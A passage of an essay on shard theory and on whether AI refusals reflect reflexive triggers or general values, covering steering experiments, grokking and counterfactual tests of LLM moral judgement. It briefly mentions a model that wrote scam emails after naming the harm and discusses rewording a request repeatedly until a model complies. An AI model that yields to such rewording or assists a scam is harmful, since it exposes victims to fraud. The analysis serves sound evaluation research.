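However, neither pattern worked in both directions. Adding the cheese pattern didn't strengthen the pursuit of cheese, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't weaken the pull of the corner. In most of the mazes the researchers show, subtracting the cheese pattern had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, so the intervention may have hidden the cheese from the network without changing how strongly the network responds to it.

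The researchers found influences that depend on context, but they studied networks that had finished training, so they did not see such an influence begin as a reflex and become able to steer plans. Evidence of that change would matter most for the contrast between triggers and values.

### Language models

Studies have found that the values language models express depend on context, but have not traced this dependence to shards. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes how changes in the prompt pull a model's expressed values toward cues in the immediate situation, and compares this with fast, intuitive thinking in people. It also treats written reasoning as able to reshape the answer, not just amplify the model's first response to the prompt.

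*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested whether models, like people, treat risks differently when a choice is described in terms of gains rather than losses. The options had equal expected values, so a strictly consistent agent would have had no reason to change its choice with the description. The study found that the story around a choice matters as well as the gain or loss. One condition removed the words and left only the mathematics. The study's proposed explanation is that models absorb human habits of judgment along with human language.

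A competing explanation to shard theory's is that a model's choices shift with the wording because the text it learned from shifts in the same way. If so, those choices may depend little on its history of reward. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to misbehave more when the AI in a story had another name, which could reflect a shard tied to being Claude or just a good prediction of how other AIs behave in stories. Distinguishing the two explanations would require varying the situations in which a model receives reward, keeping its pretraining the same, and checking whether the contexts in which it later behaves well change accordingly.

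### Inherited values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks shard theory gives genes too small a role. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins put average heritability at 0.49. Heritability is the share of differences between people that is associated with genetic differences. Political values are about 40% heritable, and the homes people grow up in usually explain much less than one would think. Miller adds that heritability tends to rise with age. He argues that it ought to fall if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

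Pope replied that he would have guessed a heritability of about 50%. Genes can affect how strongly the reward system responds and how the brain learns, and the reward system keeps working throughout life. Turner points to mathematical ability, which is heritable although evolution can hardly have wired in algebra. These replies answer the objection, but they also mean that twin studies can do little to test the theory, because almost any heritability short of complete genetic control would fit it.

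An experiment with rats is harder for shard theory to explain. The rats learned that a cue preceded a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When researchers then made them salt-deficient, the rats were drawn to the cue, although the salty water had never been rewarding. Defenders of shard theory concede that this counts against a version based only on prediction and reward. The objection is weaker against the theory as an account of neural networks, because a language model has no body that can run short of salt. But it does weaken the case for using humans as evidence of how values form in networks.

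### Whether the account has a hole in the middle

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, summarized shard theory in nine claims in December 2022. He agreed that people who study AI need a finer-grained model than a perfectly rational agent, but he found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Turner has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake, since it doesn't yet make precise predictions.

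Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, is harsher. He thinks shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and mostly restates the common assumption that a neural network is a set of heuristics. He thinks the interesting subject is the spectrum from heuristic to agent, along which small influences combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more consistently. Another critic complains more concretely that the theory begins with rules like "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and bargain with each other, with little explanation of how the rules become such shards.

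This objection bears directly on the idea that a trigger and a value are stages of one process, because a trigger would have to turn into a value in the intermediate steps. The juice example describes some of these steps, from seeing to believing to predicting. They are plausible, but nobody has observed them in a baby's neural circuits.

Turner replied to Ngo that he had always meant interlocking heuristics from which intelligence gradually builds up, not just a pile of shallow ones. He agreed that there is a substantial gap. He had stopped developing the theory partly because the discussion had worn him out, and partly because he hadn't yet confirmed some basic suspicions by experiment, such as that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He counts the maze study as later evidence for that suspicion.

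Some readers have also objected that the correct parts of shard theory are not new. One reviewer thought most of its claims were roughly right, but found almost all of those in earlier work on prediction in the brain and on minds made of many parts, and thought the new claims were confused. Neuroscientists had already described something close to bidding in the lamprey, a primitive fish. Separate regions of its brain each promote one behavior, and another structure lets the strongest through. The region that promotes fleeing, for example, does so more strongly when a predator is near. The objection is more about who deserves credit than whether the theory is true, and older evidence for competing influences is still evidence. The reviewer also worried that the new vocabulary keeps AI researchers and neuroscientists from finding each other's work.

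### Where growth might lead

Even if influences grow more abstract, they may not become the values we hoped for. Chan expects that as developers train a system on more kinds of task, fewer shortcuts will match the reward everywhere, so training will favor systems that pursue the reward itself. An assistant might then stop reacting to the word "trick" and come to care about approval, but never about the pensioner. One reply is that training can only strengthen what a system tries. People who have never taken cocaine, for example, know how rewarding it would be, but avoid it because they can foresee what it would do to the rest of their lives.

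Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related criticism of Turner's plan for training an AI to care about diamonds. Such a system might become interested in glittering things, in being near diamonds, or in stones cut a certain way. Its eventual values would depend on how it resolved conflicts among these interests once it could reflect on them. He points out that most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care about people they can't see, or might decide that the people in front of them matter less than they had felt.

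Turner's plan assumed that the shards would reach a bargain, with each keeping some influence over the future. That would protect a concern for diamonds or for pensioners in proportion to its strength at the time, so a weak concern might not survive. The process that turns a trigger into a value could therefore also eliminate it. An assistant that protects pensioners only when somebody mentions them might come to protect anyone whose savings are at risk, or it might treat the old concern as a quirk and drop it.

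### Whether every influence should count as a value

Turner and Pope admit that their definition of "value" is unusually broad. They suggest saying "doughnut shard" instead of "doughnut value", since most people wouldn't list doughnuts among their values. A reader of another introduction to the theory similarly thought that a person's dislike of taking COVID tests was better called an "aversion" than a "value".

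The breadth of this definition matters more when the word "value" is applied to AI. If any context-dependent influence is a value, then a network that refuses whenever the word "trick" appears has a value against that word. We would then conclude that AI systems have values rather than mere reflexes without examining any system, and that conclusion wouldn't help us predict whether the assistant will write the bank letters.

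Psychologists use "value" to mean a goal that guides people across situations. This definition excludes the doughnut and the word "trick", but it allows values to depend on context. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that discussing a decision with a language model temporarily shifts people's priorities toward themselves, even though the model makes no recommendation. A person can keep the same goals across situations but rank them differently from one conversation to the next.

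One way to avoid the problem is to call all of these influences shards and keep "value" for those that respond to a consideration, such as harm, across varied situations. This would not weaken shard theory, since its claim about growth needs different words for the early and late stages. But the definition would have to specify how varied the situations must be, and the maze network shows why that is hard. The network went after cheese in most of the new mazes, including many where the cheese was far from anywhere it had been placed in training, and in the rest it went to an empty corner.

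## From a list of triggers to a general principle

Shard theorists think a trigger can turn into a value by degrees, but nobody can yet measure those degrees in a real network. An invented example small enough to enumerate completely can illustrate what such a scale would measure and which tests would show where a system falls on it.

### Twelve warning signs

Suppose an assistant checks every request for 12 warning signs, such as the writer pretending to be someone else, a requested letter asking its recipient to tell nobody, or a transfer of money. Each sign is either present or absent, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 kinds of request. The principle is "refuse if at least six signs are present". Counting signs is a crude substitute for concern about harm, but the principle is general because it decides every case by the same consideration.

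Of the 4,096 kinds of request, 924 have exactly six signs, 792 have seven, 495 have eight, and so on up to the single kind that has all 12. The assistant should refuse

$$924+792+495+220+66+12+1=2510$$

kinds and help with the other 1,586. There are at least three ways to store this principle:

- a table with 4,096 entries, one answer for each kind of request
- a list of 924 triggers, each a set of six signs that sets off a refusal whenever all six are present, whatever else the request contains
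- 13 numbers, namely a weight for each sign and a threshold

In the last version, the assistant refuses if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} w_i x_i \ge t$$

where xᵢ is 1 if sign i is present and 0 if it is absent, every weight wᵢ is 1, and the threshold t is 6.

All three versions give the same answer to every request, so no conversation could show which one an assistant uses. The list of triggers can't be shorter without causing mistakes. Each request with exactly six signs needs its own trigger, because a trigger that required only five of those signs would also go off on a request with just those five, which the assistant should help with.

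### A list with most of its triggers missing

Training never covers everything, so suppose the assistant has learned only 100 of the 924 triggers, chosen at random. A request with k signs contains m sets of six signs, where m is the number of ways of choosing six things from k. The list misses the request only if none of those m sets is among the 100 triggers. The chance of catching it is therefore

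$$1-\binom{924-m}{100}\Big/\binom{924}{100}$$

For a request with six signs, m is 1 and the chance that the list catches it is 100/924, or about 11%. For a request with seven signs, m is 7. The chance that all seven sets are missing from the list is 824/924 × 823/923 × … × 818/918, or about 0.45, so the list catches about 55% of these requests.

| Signs present | Kinds of request | Sets of six in each | Chance of refusal | Expected refusals |
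|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 924 | 1 | 11% | 100 |
| 7 | 792 | 7 | 55% | 438 |
| 8 | 495 | 28 | 96% | 476 |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 84 or more | over 99.99% | 299 |
| All that it should refuse | 2,510 | | 52% | 1,313 |

So about a ninth of the triggers produce just over half of the refusals. The list never causes a mistaken refusal, because every trigger requires at least six signs.

If a tester tried all 299 kinds of request that have nine or more signs, fewer than one such list in a hundred would miss any of them, so the tester would probably credit the assistant with the principle. With well-chosen triggers, 20 would be enough. The developer could group the signs into six pairs and make a trigger from every combination of three pairs. A request with nine or more signs lacks at most three, so at least three of its pairs are complete and their trigger goes off. An assistant trained and tested only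 on these flagrant requests could therefore get a perfect score with just those 20 triggers.

Borderline requests are much more informative. If the tester picks three requests at random from those with exactly six signs, a system with a list of 100 triggers will refuse all three only about once in 800 tries. Similarly, the man who wants the pensioner's savings will do badly if he includes many signs, but well if he removes them one at a time until the request is only just harmful.

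An assistant that counts the signs carelessly will also make most of its mistakes near six. But it should do about equally well whichever seven signs are present, while an assistant using the incomplete list always refuses some seven-sign requests and always lets others through. The test doesn't show whether the signs are the right ones. If the 12 signs were words such as "trick" and "savings", an assistant that counted them perfectly would still be reacting to vocabulary.

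The example also supports the idea of a continuum. With 300 triggers, the list would catch 32% of the six-sign requests, 94% of the seven-sign ones and 73% of all the requests it should refuse. Its coverage keeps rising as it gains triggers, and no single trigger turns it from a list into a principle, yet with all 924 it does everything the principle does.

### A table that holds every answer

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether identical behavior is enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) considered the view that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagined a machine that stores a list, written by programmers, of every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the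 next line. After each new sentence, it searches only the conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

The machine would converse sensibly for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. By the same reasoning, the person who filled in the table of 4,096 answers followed the principle about warning signs, but the table itself doesn't. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. That argument can't be used to distinguish the three versions for the 12 signs, which behave identically by construction, so any difference between them must lie in how they are stored.

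Critics also objected that Block's machine couldn't exist. Block estimated that there are about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, though he admitted that his figure for how many sentences make sense was arbitrary. He answered that a definition of intelligence fails if a counterexample is logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. But the table's size matters a lot for real networks, because none could store an answer for every request. A network that handles a huge variety of new requests well must be using something shorter than a table.

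An assistant that behaves well isn't necessarily using a principle, however. Block suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small store of conversations with "a bag of tricks". He was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A complete table can be ruled out, so an assistant that behaves well without a principle is probably using a large collection of tricks.

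### Rules and similarity

Psychologists face the same problem when they study how people classify things. Someone may decide that an animal is a dog by applying a rule, such as "if it barks and is furry, it's a dog", or by comparing it with dogs they remember. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) discusses a case very like the 12 signs, in which an imaginary animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. A system that applies this rule would classify every animal the same way as one that compares each animal with a typical builder, or as a simple network with weights and a threshold.

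Hahn and Chater nevertheless defend the distinction, based on how a system matches a new case to what it has stored. The match may be strict or partial, and the stored item may be more abstract than the new case or just as specific. Using a rule typically involves a strict match to an abstract item, while judging similarity typically involves a partial match to a specific one. Strict matching to specific items gives what they call a "memory bank", such as the table of 4,096 answers. So rules and similarity differ along two dimensions, and a single scale can't represent the memory bank.

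The network with 12 weights and a threshold falls outside Hahn and Chater's scheme, because it doesn't compare the animal with any stored rule or example. They separate following a rule from behaving as a rule describes. The planets move according to Newton's laws without representing them, and on this view the network's 13 numbers don't represent a rule either. But a principle doesn't have to be a stored sentence, and the 13 numbers make the same 12 considerations count in every request, as general considerations must, even if the system couldn't describe what it is doing.

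*Is this what the debate on rules was about?* (Hahn, 2005) criticizes a proposal to put rules and similarity on one scale. The proposal counted a judgment as rule-based if one or a few of an object's properties decided it, and as similarity-based if most of them did. Hahn objected that this treats a consequence of how the mind works as the definition. Someone who calls a refusal deep because it withstood an attack makes the same mistake. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum had argued in 1999 that rules and similarity are both special cases of one kind of statistical learning, but that the distinction may still help describe the shortcuts a mind takes to approximate that learning.

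Hahn and Chater reviewed the experiments meant to tell rules from similarity and found none decisive alone, though several together could be persuasive. They also pointed out that systems with identical behavior can differ in how they learn, how easy they are to modify, and how they respond to noise. The example of the 12 signs shows how large these differences can be. If developers discover a thirteenth sign and keep the threshold at six, the version with weights needs one more number, while the full list needs 792 more triggers. Deleting one trigger from the full list changes the assistant's answer for one kind of request, while setting one weight to zero changes it for 462 kinds, those with that sign and exactly five others. An investigator who can alter a system may therefore be able to tell a complete list from a principle, even though the two give the same answer to every request.

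### Bags of heuristics

Language models do some of their arithmetic with something between a list and a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four open models answer questions such as "226 − 68 =". It found that about 200 neurons (single units in a network) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the models' correct answers. In the version of Llama 3 studied most closely, 91% of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. The correct answer, 158, got the highest score because many such neurons each raised its score a little.

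Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models relied on neither a robust algorithm nor memorized sums. When they switched off all neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on questions that fitted the pattern, and by less on other questions.

The models' mistakes differed from those of the incomplete list of triggers. The questions they got wrong matched more of the heuristics, on average, than the ones they got right, but the heuristics raised the score of the correct answer by slightly less. A list of triggers needs only one match, whereas the effects of these heuristics add up, much as the 12 weights do. A system can therefore be made of parts that resemble a list of triggers and still combine them in a way that resembles weighing considerations.

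*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven open models that were asked which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close. For one model, the researchers tried to predict how strongly it would prefer one answer to the other. The table shows how much of the variation they could explain from the true difference in size, and from two crude cues: which number was larger and which unit was larger.

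| Information used | All comparisons | Quantities within a factor of about 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in size | 69% | 2% |
| Two crude cues | 82% | 76% |

Among the close comparisons, the true difference explained almost nothing. Across all the comparisons, it did nearly as well as the cues, which could make the model appear to convert the units and compare the results. In the example, 110 is larger than 1.2 but a centimeter is smaller than a meter, so the cues point in opposite directions. As with the 12 signs, only the borderline cases separated the explanations.

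A model can also have a general method and not use it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula that predicts how accuracy on addition falls as numbers get longer. The formula worked for two models but not for Google's Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. It also worked for Gemini Pro once the researchers instructed the models to split the numbers into digits and follow fixed steps. They suspect that Gemini Pro had been choosing different methods for different lengths. An assistant might similarly be able to reason about harm but still respond to cues when nothing prompts it to reason.

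The arithmetic results are good evidence on the narrow question of whether networks learn heuristics when a simple general method exists, because researchers know the general method for arithmetic and can look for it. They may not carry over to refusal, which is a different task, and many of the models were small and had to answer without writing out any steps.

### Grokking

A network sometimes seems to change abruptly from a list to a principle, rather than gradually. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an apparent example in *Grokking*. They trained a small network on half of a table of divisions modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which the numbers start again from 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it showed little sign of doing better than chance until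 about 100,000 steps, and it approached perfect accuracy only after about a million. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs added numbers modulo 113 after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It placed the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and added them by turning the circle. For the sum of a and b, the score it gave to each possible answer c was approximately

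$$\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where k takes five values that differ from one trained network to another and αₖ is a positive weight. Each cosine is greatest when c is the correct answer, since a + b − c is then 0 or 113. When the researchers removed these five components, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed the other 95%, the network did slightly better. This is a general method, which works just as well for pairs that weren't in the training data.

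The change inside the network was gradual, however. The network first memorized the training pairs, and then the circular method grew steadily while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped when the remains of the memorized solution disappeared, after the network had already learned the general one. The two mechanisms remained distinct while their proportions changed gradually, although a defender of the continuum can say that the jump was only in the behavior. If values develop this way, a network halfway through the process has both a list and a principle, and it may use either.

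Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the general method wins. Developers often train networks with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so the network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the training examples, θ stands for the parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. As the number of examples grows, memorizing needs larger parameters, while the parameters a general method needs stay the same size. The 12 signs give a rough analogy. Two triggers specify 12 signs in total, which is about as compact as the 13 numbers, but 100 triggers specify 600. Training should therefore favor memorizing when there are few examples and the general method above some critical number.

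The researchers used this explanation to predict two effects that nobody had reported, and then observed both. A network that had learned the general method went back to memorizing when they trained it further on a much smaller set of examples. When the training set was close to the critical size, some networks ended with a mixture of the two solutions and got 83% of new cases right. If refusal training worked the same way, later training on a narrow set of examples could turn a principle back into a list of triggers. But these experiments used simple arithmetic, so they don't show that it would.

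Networks also don't always learn by grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the range of model sizes that consistently grok narrows as the numbers in the arithmetic get larger. In the one model whose training Nikankin and colleagues could follow, the heuristics they studied built up gradually, and no general method had replaced them by the end of training.

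Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for a similar delay in the early pretraining of small language models. They gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy first on pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and only later on the rest. A sixth pattern showed no delay, and the researchers had already excluded patterns that the models learned too quickly or never learned well. Their results suggest that language models can learn familiar phrases before the general pattern, but not that they always do.

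### Blurred boundaries

Even if none of this had favored two separate mechanisms, and lists shaded gradually into principles, the distinction could still be a good one. No single hair decides whether a man is bald, but some men are bald and others plainly aren't. Likewise, no single trigger turns a list into the equivalent of the principle, but a list of 100 triggers would miss about 1,200 kinds of request that the principle would refuse.

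Closeness to a principle has more than one dimension, just as baldness depends on both the number of hairs and their arrangement. The full list of 924 triggers covers every case but is not compact. A set of 12 weights with one wrongly set to zero is compact but gives 462 wrong answers. An assistant could improve in coverage or compactness alone, and a single score for how principled it is would not show which had changed.

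## Counterfactual robustness as a test

In the example of the 12 signs, an investigator could try every kind of request, but nobody can list all the requests a real assistant might receive. It is more practical to take one request, change a single detail, and see whether the decision changes. An assistant that cares about the pensioner's loss should still decline to write the letters if the man names a different bank, but should write them if they are props for a class on fraud.

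### Invariance and sensitivity

Each check compares the decision on a request x with the decision on an edited version x′. Invariance is the share of pairs in which the decision stays the same when only irrelevant details differ. Sensitivity is the share in which it changes when the reason for it changes and the wording stays as close as possible. If d is the decision, I the set of pairs with irrelevant edits and R the set with relevant ones, then

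$$\text{Inv}=\frac{\#\{(x,x')\in I:\ d(x)=d(x')\}}{\#I},\qquad \text{Sen}=\frac{\#\{(x,x')\in R:\ d(x)\neq d(x')\}}{\#R}$$

Outcome devaluation is a test of sensitivity for rats and people.

A filter that refuses everything scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. A system that refuses 90% of requests at random scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on invariance, the probability that it makes the same decision twice, and 0.18 on sensitivity, the probability that it makes two different decisions. The two scores add up to 1 for any system whose decisions don't depend on what the request is about, so only a sum above 1 is evidence that the content matters.

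| System | Invariance | Sensitivity | Excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that always refuses | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random refusal of 90% of requests | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Model B has the larger excess, but the pensioner's family would want model A. Suppose both models refuse the man's original request, and he then rewords it ten times in ten new conversations. If each rewording has an independent chance of changing the decision, model A writes the letters at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and model B with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A teacher who wants the letters as props would want model B, which writes them for the teacher 85% of the time, compared with only 40% for model A.

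A weighted average doesn't settle the matter either, because the ranking depends on the weights. If invariance gets weight w and sensitivity gets 1 − w, model A scores higher whenever w is above 0.75. The right weight depends on who uses the assistant and how much harm a mistake does, not on how deep its disposition is. The two scores are more informative side by side. For example, the models that criticized an absurd rule and then enforced it anyway probably resembled model A.

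Even then, the scores can mislead. An assistant that wrote the letters for the swindler and refused the teacher would have perfect sensitivity on that pair, so a change in decision should count only if both decisions are right. Replies also vary by chance, as Grok's did. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, two identical copies of it will get the same decision only 82% of the time, so an invariance score of 0.82 for reworded copies would not be evidence that the wording had any effect.

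High sensitivity can also come from a cue. The teacher's request contains the word "class", and a model may have learned to associate that word with helping. An investigator can test this with two more requests: one that mentions a class although the letters will still go to the pensioner, and one that makes her safe without using the word. A model that responds to the danger will help whenever she is safe, while a model that responds to the word will help whenever it appears.

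### Testing moral competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues argued for tests of this kind in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of coauthor Joshua May's university, they want to test competence, meaning the right answers for the right reasons, and not just performance. They think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

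The main obstacle is the facsimile problem. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to contain. Training data also includes most of the moral test questions that people have written, along with commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of that reasoning.

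The *Nature* paper therefore calls for new, adversarial questions designed to make an imitation fail. *Moral evaluations*, a set of course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives an example with two versions. A man and his wife want a child, but he is infertile and doesn't know it, and his father offers to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. In both, the husband and the child would be half-siblings. A model that reacts to the family relationship will condemn both versions, whereas one that responds to deceit and consent should judge them differently. But the versions differ in several ways, so a model that judges them differently might be responding to the sex rather than the deceit.

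In a more confirmatory test, investigators swap relevant and irrelevant details in each question and check that the model's answers respond only to the relevant ones, as a competent model's should. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Investigators would also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short open reply instead of a multiple-choice answer.

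A model could pass all of this and still be a facsimile, since the full list of 924 triggers would pass any test that the principle passes. The test can only establish what a model's decisions depend on. That might satisfy May, who told the *Reporter* that "AI should be sensitive to morally relevant reasons". He doesn't think current systems are competent, but he allows that future ones might be. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* also challenges each step of a model's argument, assuming that an imitation will fail when someone questions a particular inference. This test is harder to pass by imitation, but models' training data also contains a great many arguments in which people answer such challenges.

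In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether models can pick out the relevant details for themselves. In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 short moral stories from earlier studies. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers, judging, among other things, which better identified the morally important features. The second experiment, with 586 new judges, used 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated how often judges would prefer each model's answer to a member of the public's.

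| Model | Preferred on published stories | Preferred on new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Three models did worse than the public on the new stories, but none did on the published ones. Professional philosophers, who joined the second experiment, did no better than the public. The models are now old. Apart from the presence of irrelevant details, the two experiments differed in their stories and judges, who were mostly North American in the first and mostly British in the second. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each story, which made the human standard harder to beat.

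A cleaner comparison gives the same model the same story with and without irrelevant material. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, using 1,000 stories and eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They inserted an unrelated emotional anecdote, added irrelevant details to the story, or put someone else's chat history before it. Each model listed the morally relevant features it saw, and a separate program turned the lists into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning the same direction. Depending on the model, the average similarity was 0.80 to 0.86 between lists for the original and altered versions of a story, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 between lists for unrelated stories. For a very small model, included to check that the measure could detect failure, similarity fell to about the level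 of unrelated stories in several conditions.

The clutter often changed how many features the models listed, and the researchers can't rule out that their measure missed some moral changes. They also note that a model that gave the same generic list for every story would score as perfectly invariant. A more important limit for the case of the assistant and the pensioner is that the models had to list considerations, not make a decision. A model can name a consideration without acting on it, as GPT-5 did when it cited the harm of a scam and then wrote the emails.

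### How the question changes the answer

Models' decisions seem less stable than the considerations they list. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' moral verdicts. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences were untenable because the presentation of the options had confounded them.

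In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to a range of models. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often favored doing nothing over acting. The preprint reports a second study, with 490 people, that found the omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their decisions depended on whether the question asked about doing something or about refraining from it. The people showed no such tendency. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in the models when the dilemmas came from everyday life.

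Suppose someone asks a model whether a nurse should report a colleague's mistake, and it answers "no". They then ask whether she should keep quiet about it, and the model answers "no" again. The answers contradict each other, and we can't infer the model's position on what the nurse should do from either one.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the model's view from the effect of the question. Take one course of action, and let p₊ be the probability that the model backs it when backing it means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when backing it means answering "no". Then

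$$z=p_{+}+p_{-}-1,\qquad b=p_{+}-p_{-}$$

Here z measures the model's stance toward the action, from −1 to 1, and b measures its bias toward the word "yes". If p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.9, z is 0.1 and b is −0.7, so the model is almost neutral about the action and strongly biased toward answering "no".

Huang ran about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas with ten models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. All 23 showed at least one effect of the form of the question. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall pull of −0.91, which Huang separated into −0.70 from the word itself and −0.21 from its position by also reversing the order of "yes" and "no". GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, had an overall pull of only −0.08, close enough to zero to pass the usual check. But when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels and varied everything else, it still tended to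 affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. Comparing a question with its opposite can't reveal this tendency, so a model may look invariant under one set of edits only because those edits don't expose its bias.

Huang also had each model rate the actions on numerical scales, using 24 versions of the rating task that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. A model's stance toward a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 between versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. When models instead wrote their decisions in ordinary sentences and another model recorded what they had decided, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. Much of the instability therefore came from the yes/no format, and the models' underlying stances were fairly steady.

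### Which details are irrelevant

Hardly anyone thinks that the label on an option matters morally, but whether the difference between acting and refraining matters is much more controversial. Many people, and a long tradition in ethics, hold that it is worse to harm someone than to let them come to harm. If that is right, a model that changes its answer when an action becomes an omission is responding to a reason, but if only outcomes matter, it is failing a test of invariance. An investigator therefore has to take a position on this question before scoring the model's answers.

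The same thing happens with the letters. Three assistants could all decline the man's original request, one out of concern for the pensioner's welfare, another from a dislike of deceiving people, and the third out of respect for the law. The table shows the decision each consideration alone would favor after a change in the request.

| What the letters would now do | Welfare | Honesty | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
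| Serve as props in a class on fraud | Help | Help | Help |
| Pose as the bank to move her savings out of a real swindler's reach | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Openly offer a lawful investment that will probably ruin her | Refuse | Help | Help |
| Mislead her, lawfully, about a surprise party | Help | Refuse | Help |

An assistant that refuses only the ruinous investment would score perfectly if the value in question is welfare and poorly if it is honesty. So an investigator can't measure counterfactual robustness without saying which value the assistant is supposed to have. The test isn't circular if the investigator names the value first and works out from it which edits should matter, because the results can then contradict the prediction. The rows where the columns disagree are the most useful, since they can show that an assistant has a different value from the one its makers intended.

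For many edits, it is easy to decide what is irrelevant. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues had two experts check the details that GPT-5.4 had added to the stories, and after 30 stories the experts agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter. Experts are much less likely to agree when welfare and honesty conflict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar accept in *Beyond Verdicts* that reasonable people disagree about morality, so there is no definitive answer key. They would assess whether a model's judgments are reasonable and consistent. Haas and colleagues suggest that different cultures may eventually need separate tests of moral competence.

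A detail can also become relevant because somebody mentions it. In the longer version of their paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues point out that readers of moral stories assume that whatever a story mentions must matter. Suppose a man asks for a birthday letter to a pensioner and adds that she lives alone and keeps cash in the house. The letter is no more harmful than before, but a sensible assistant would wonder why he mentioned these details. If the assistant became more cautious, a strict invariance test would count that as a mistake.

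### Random edits and hostile ones

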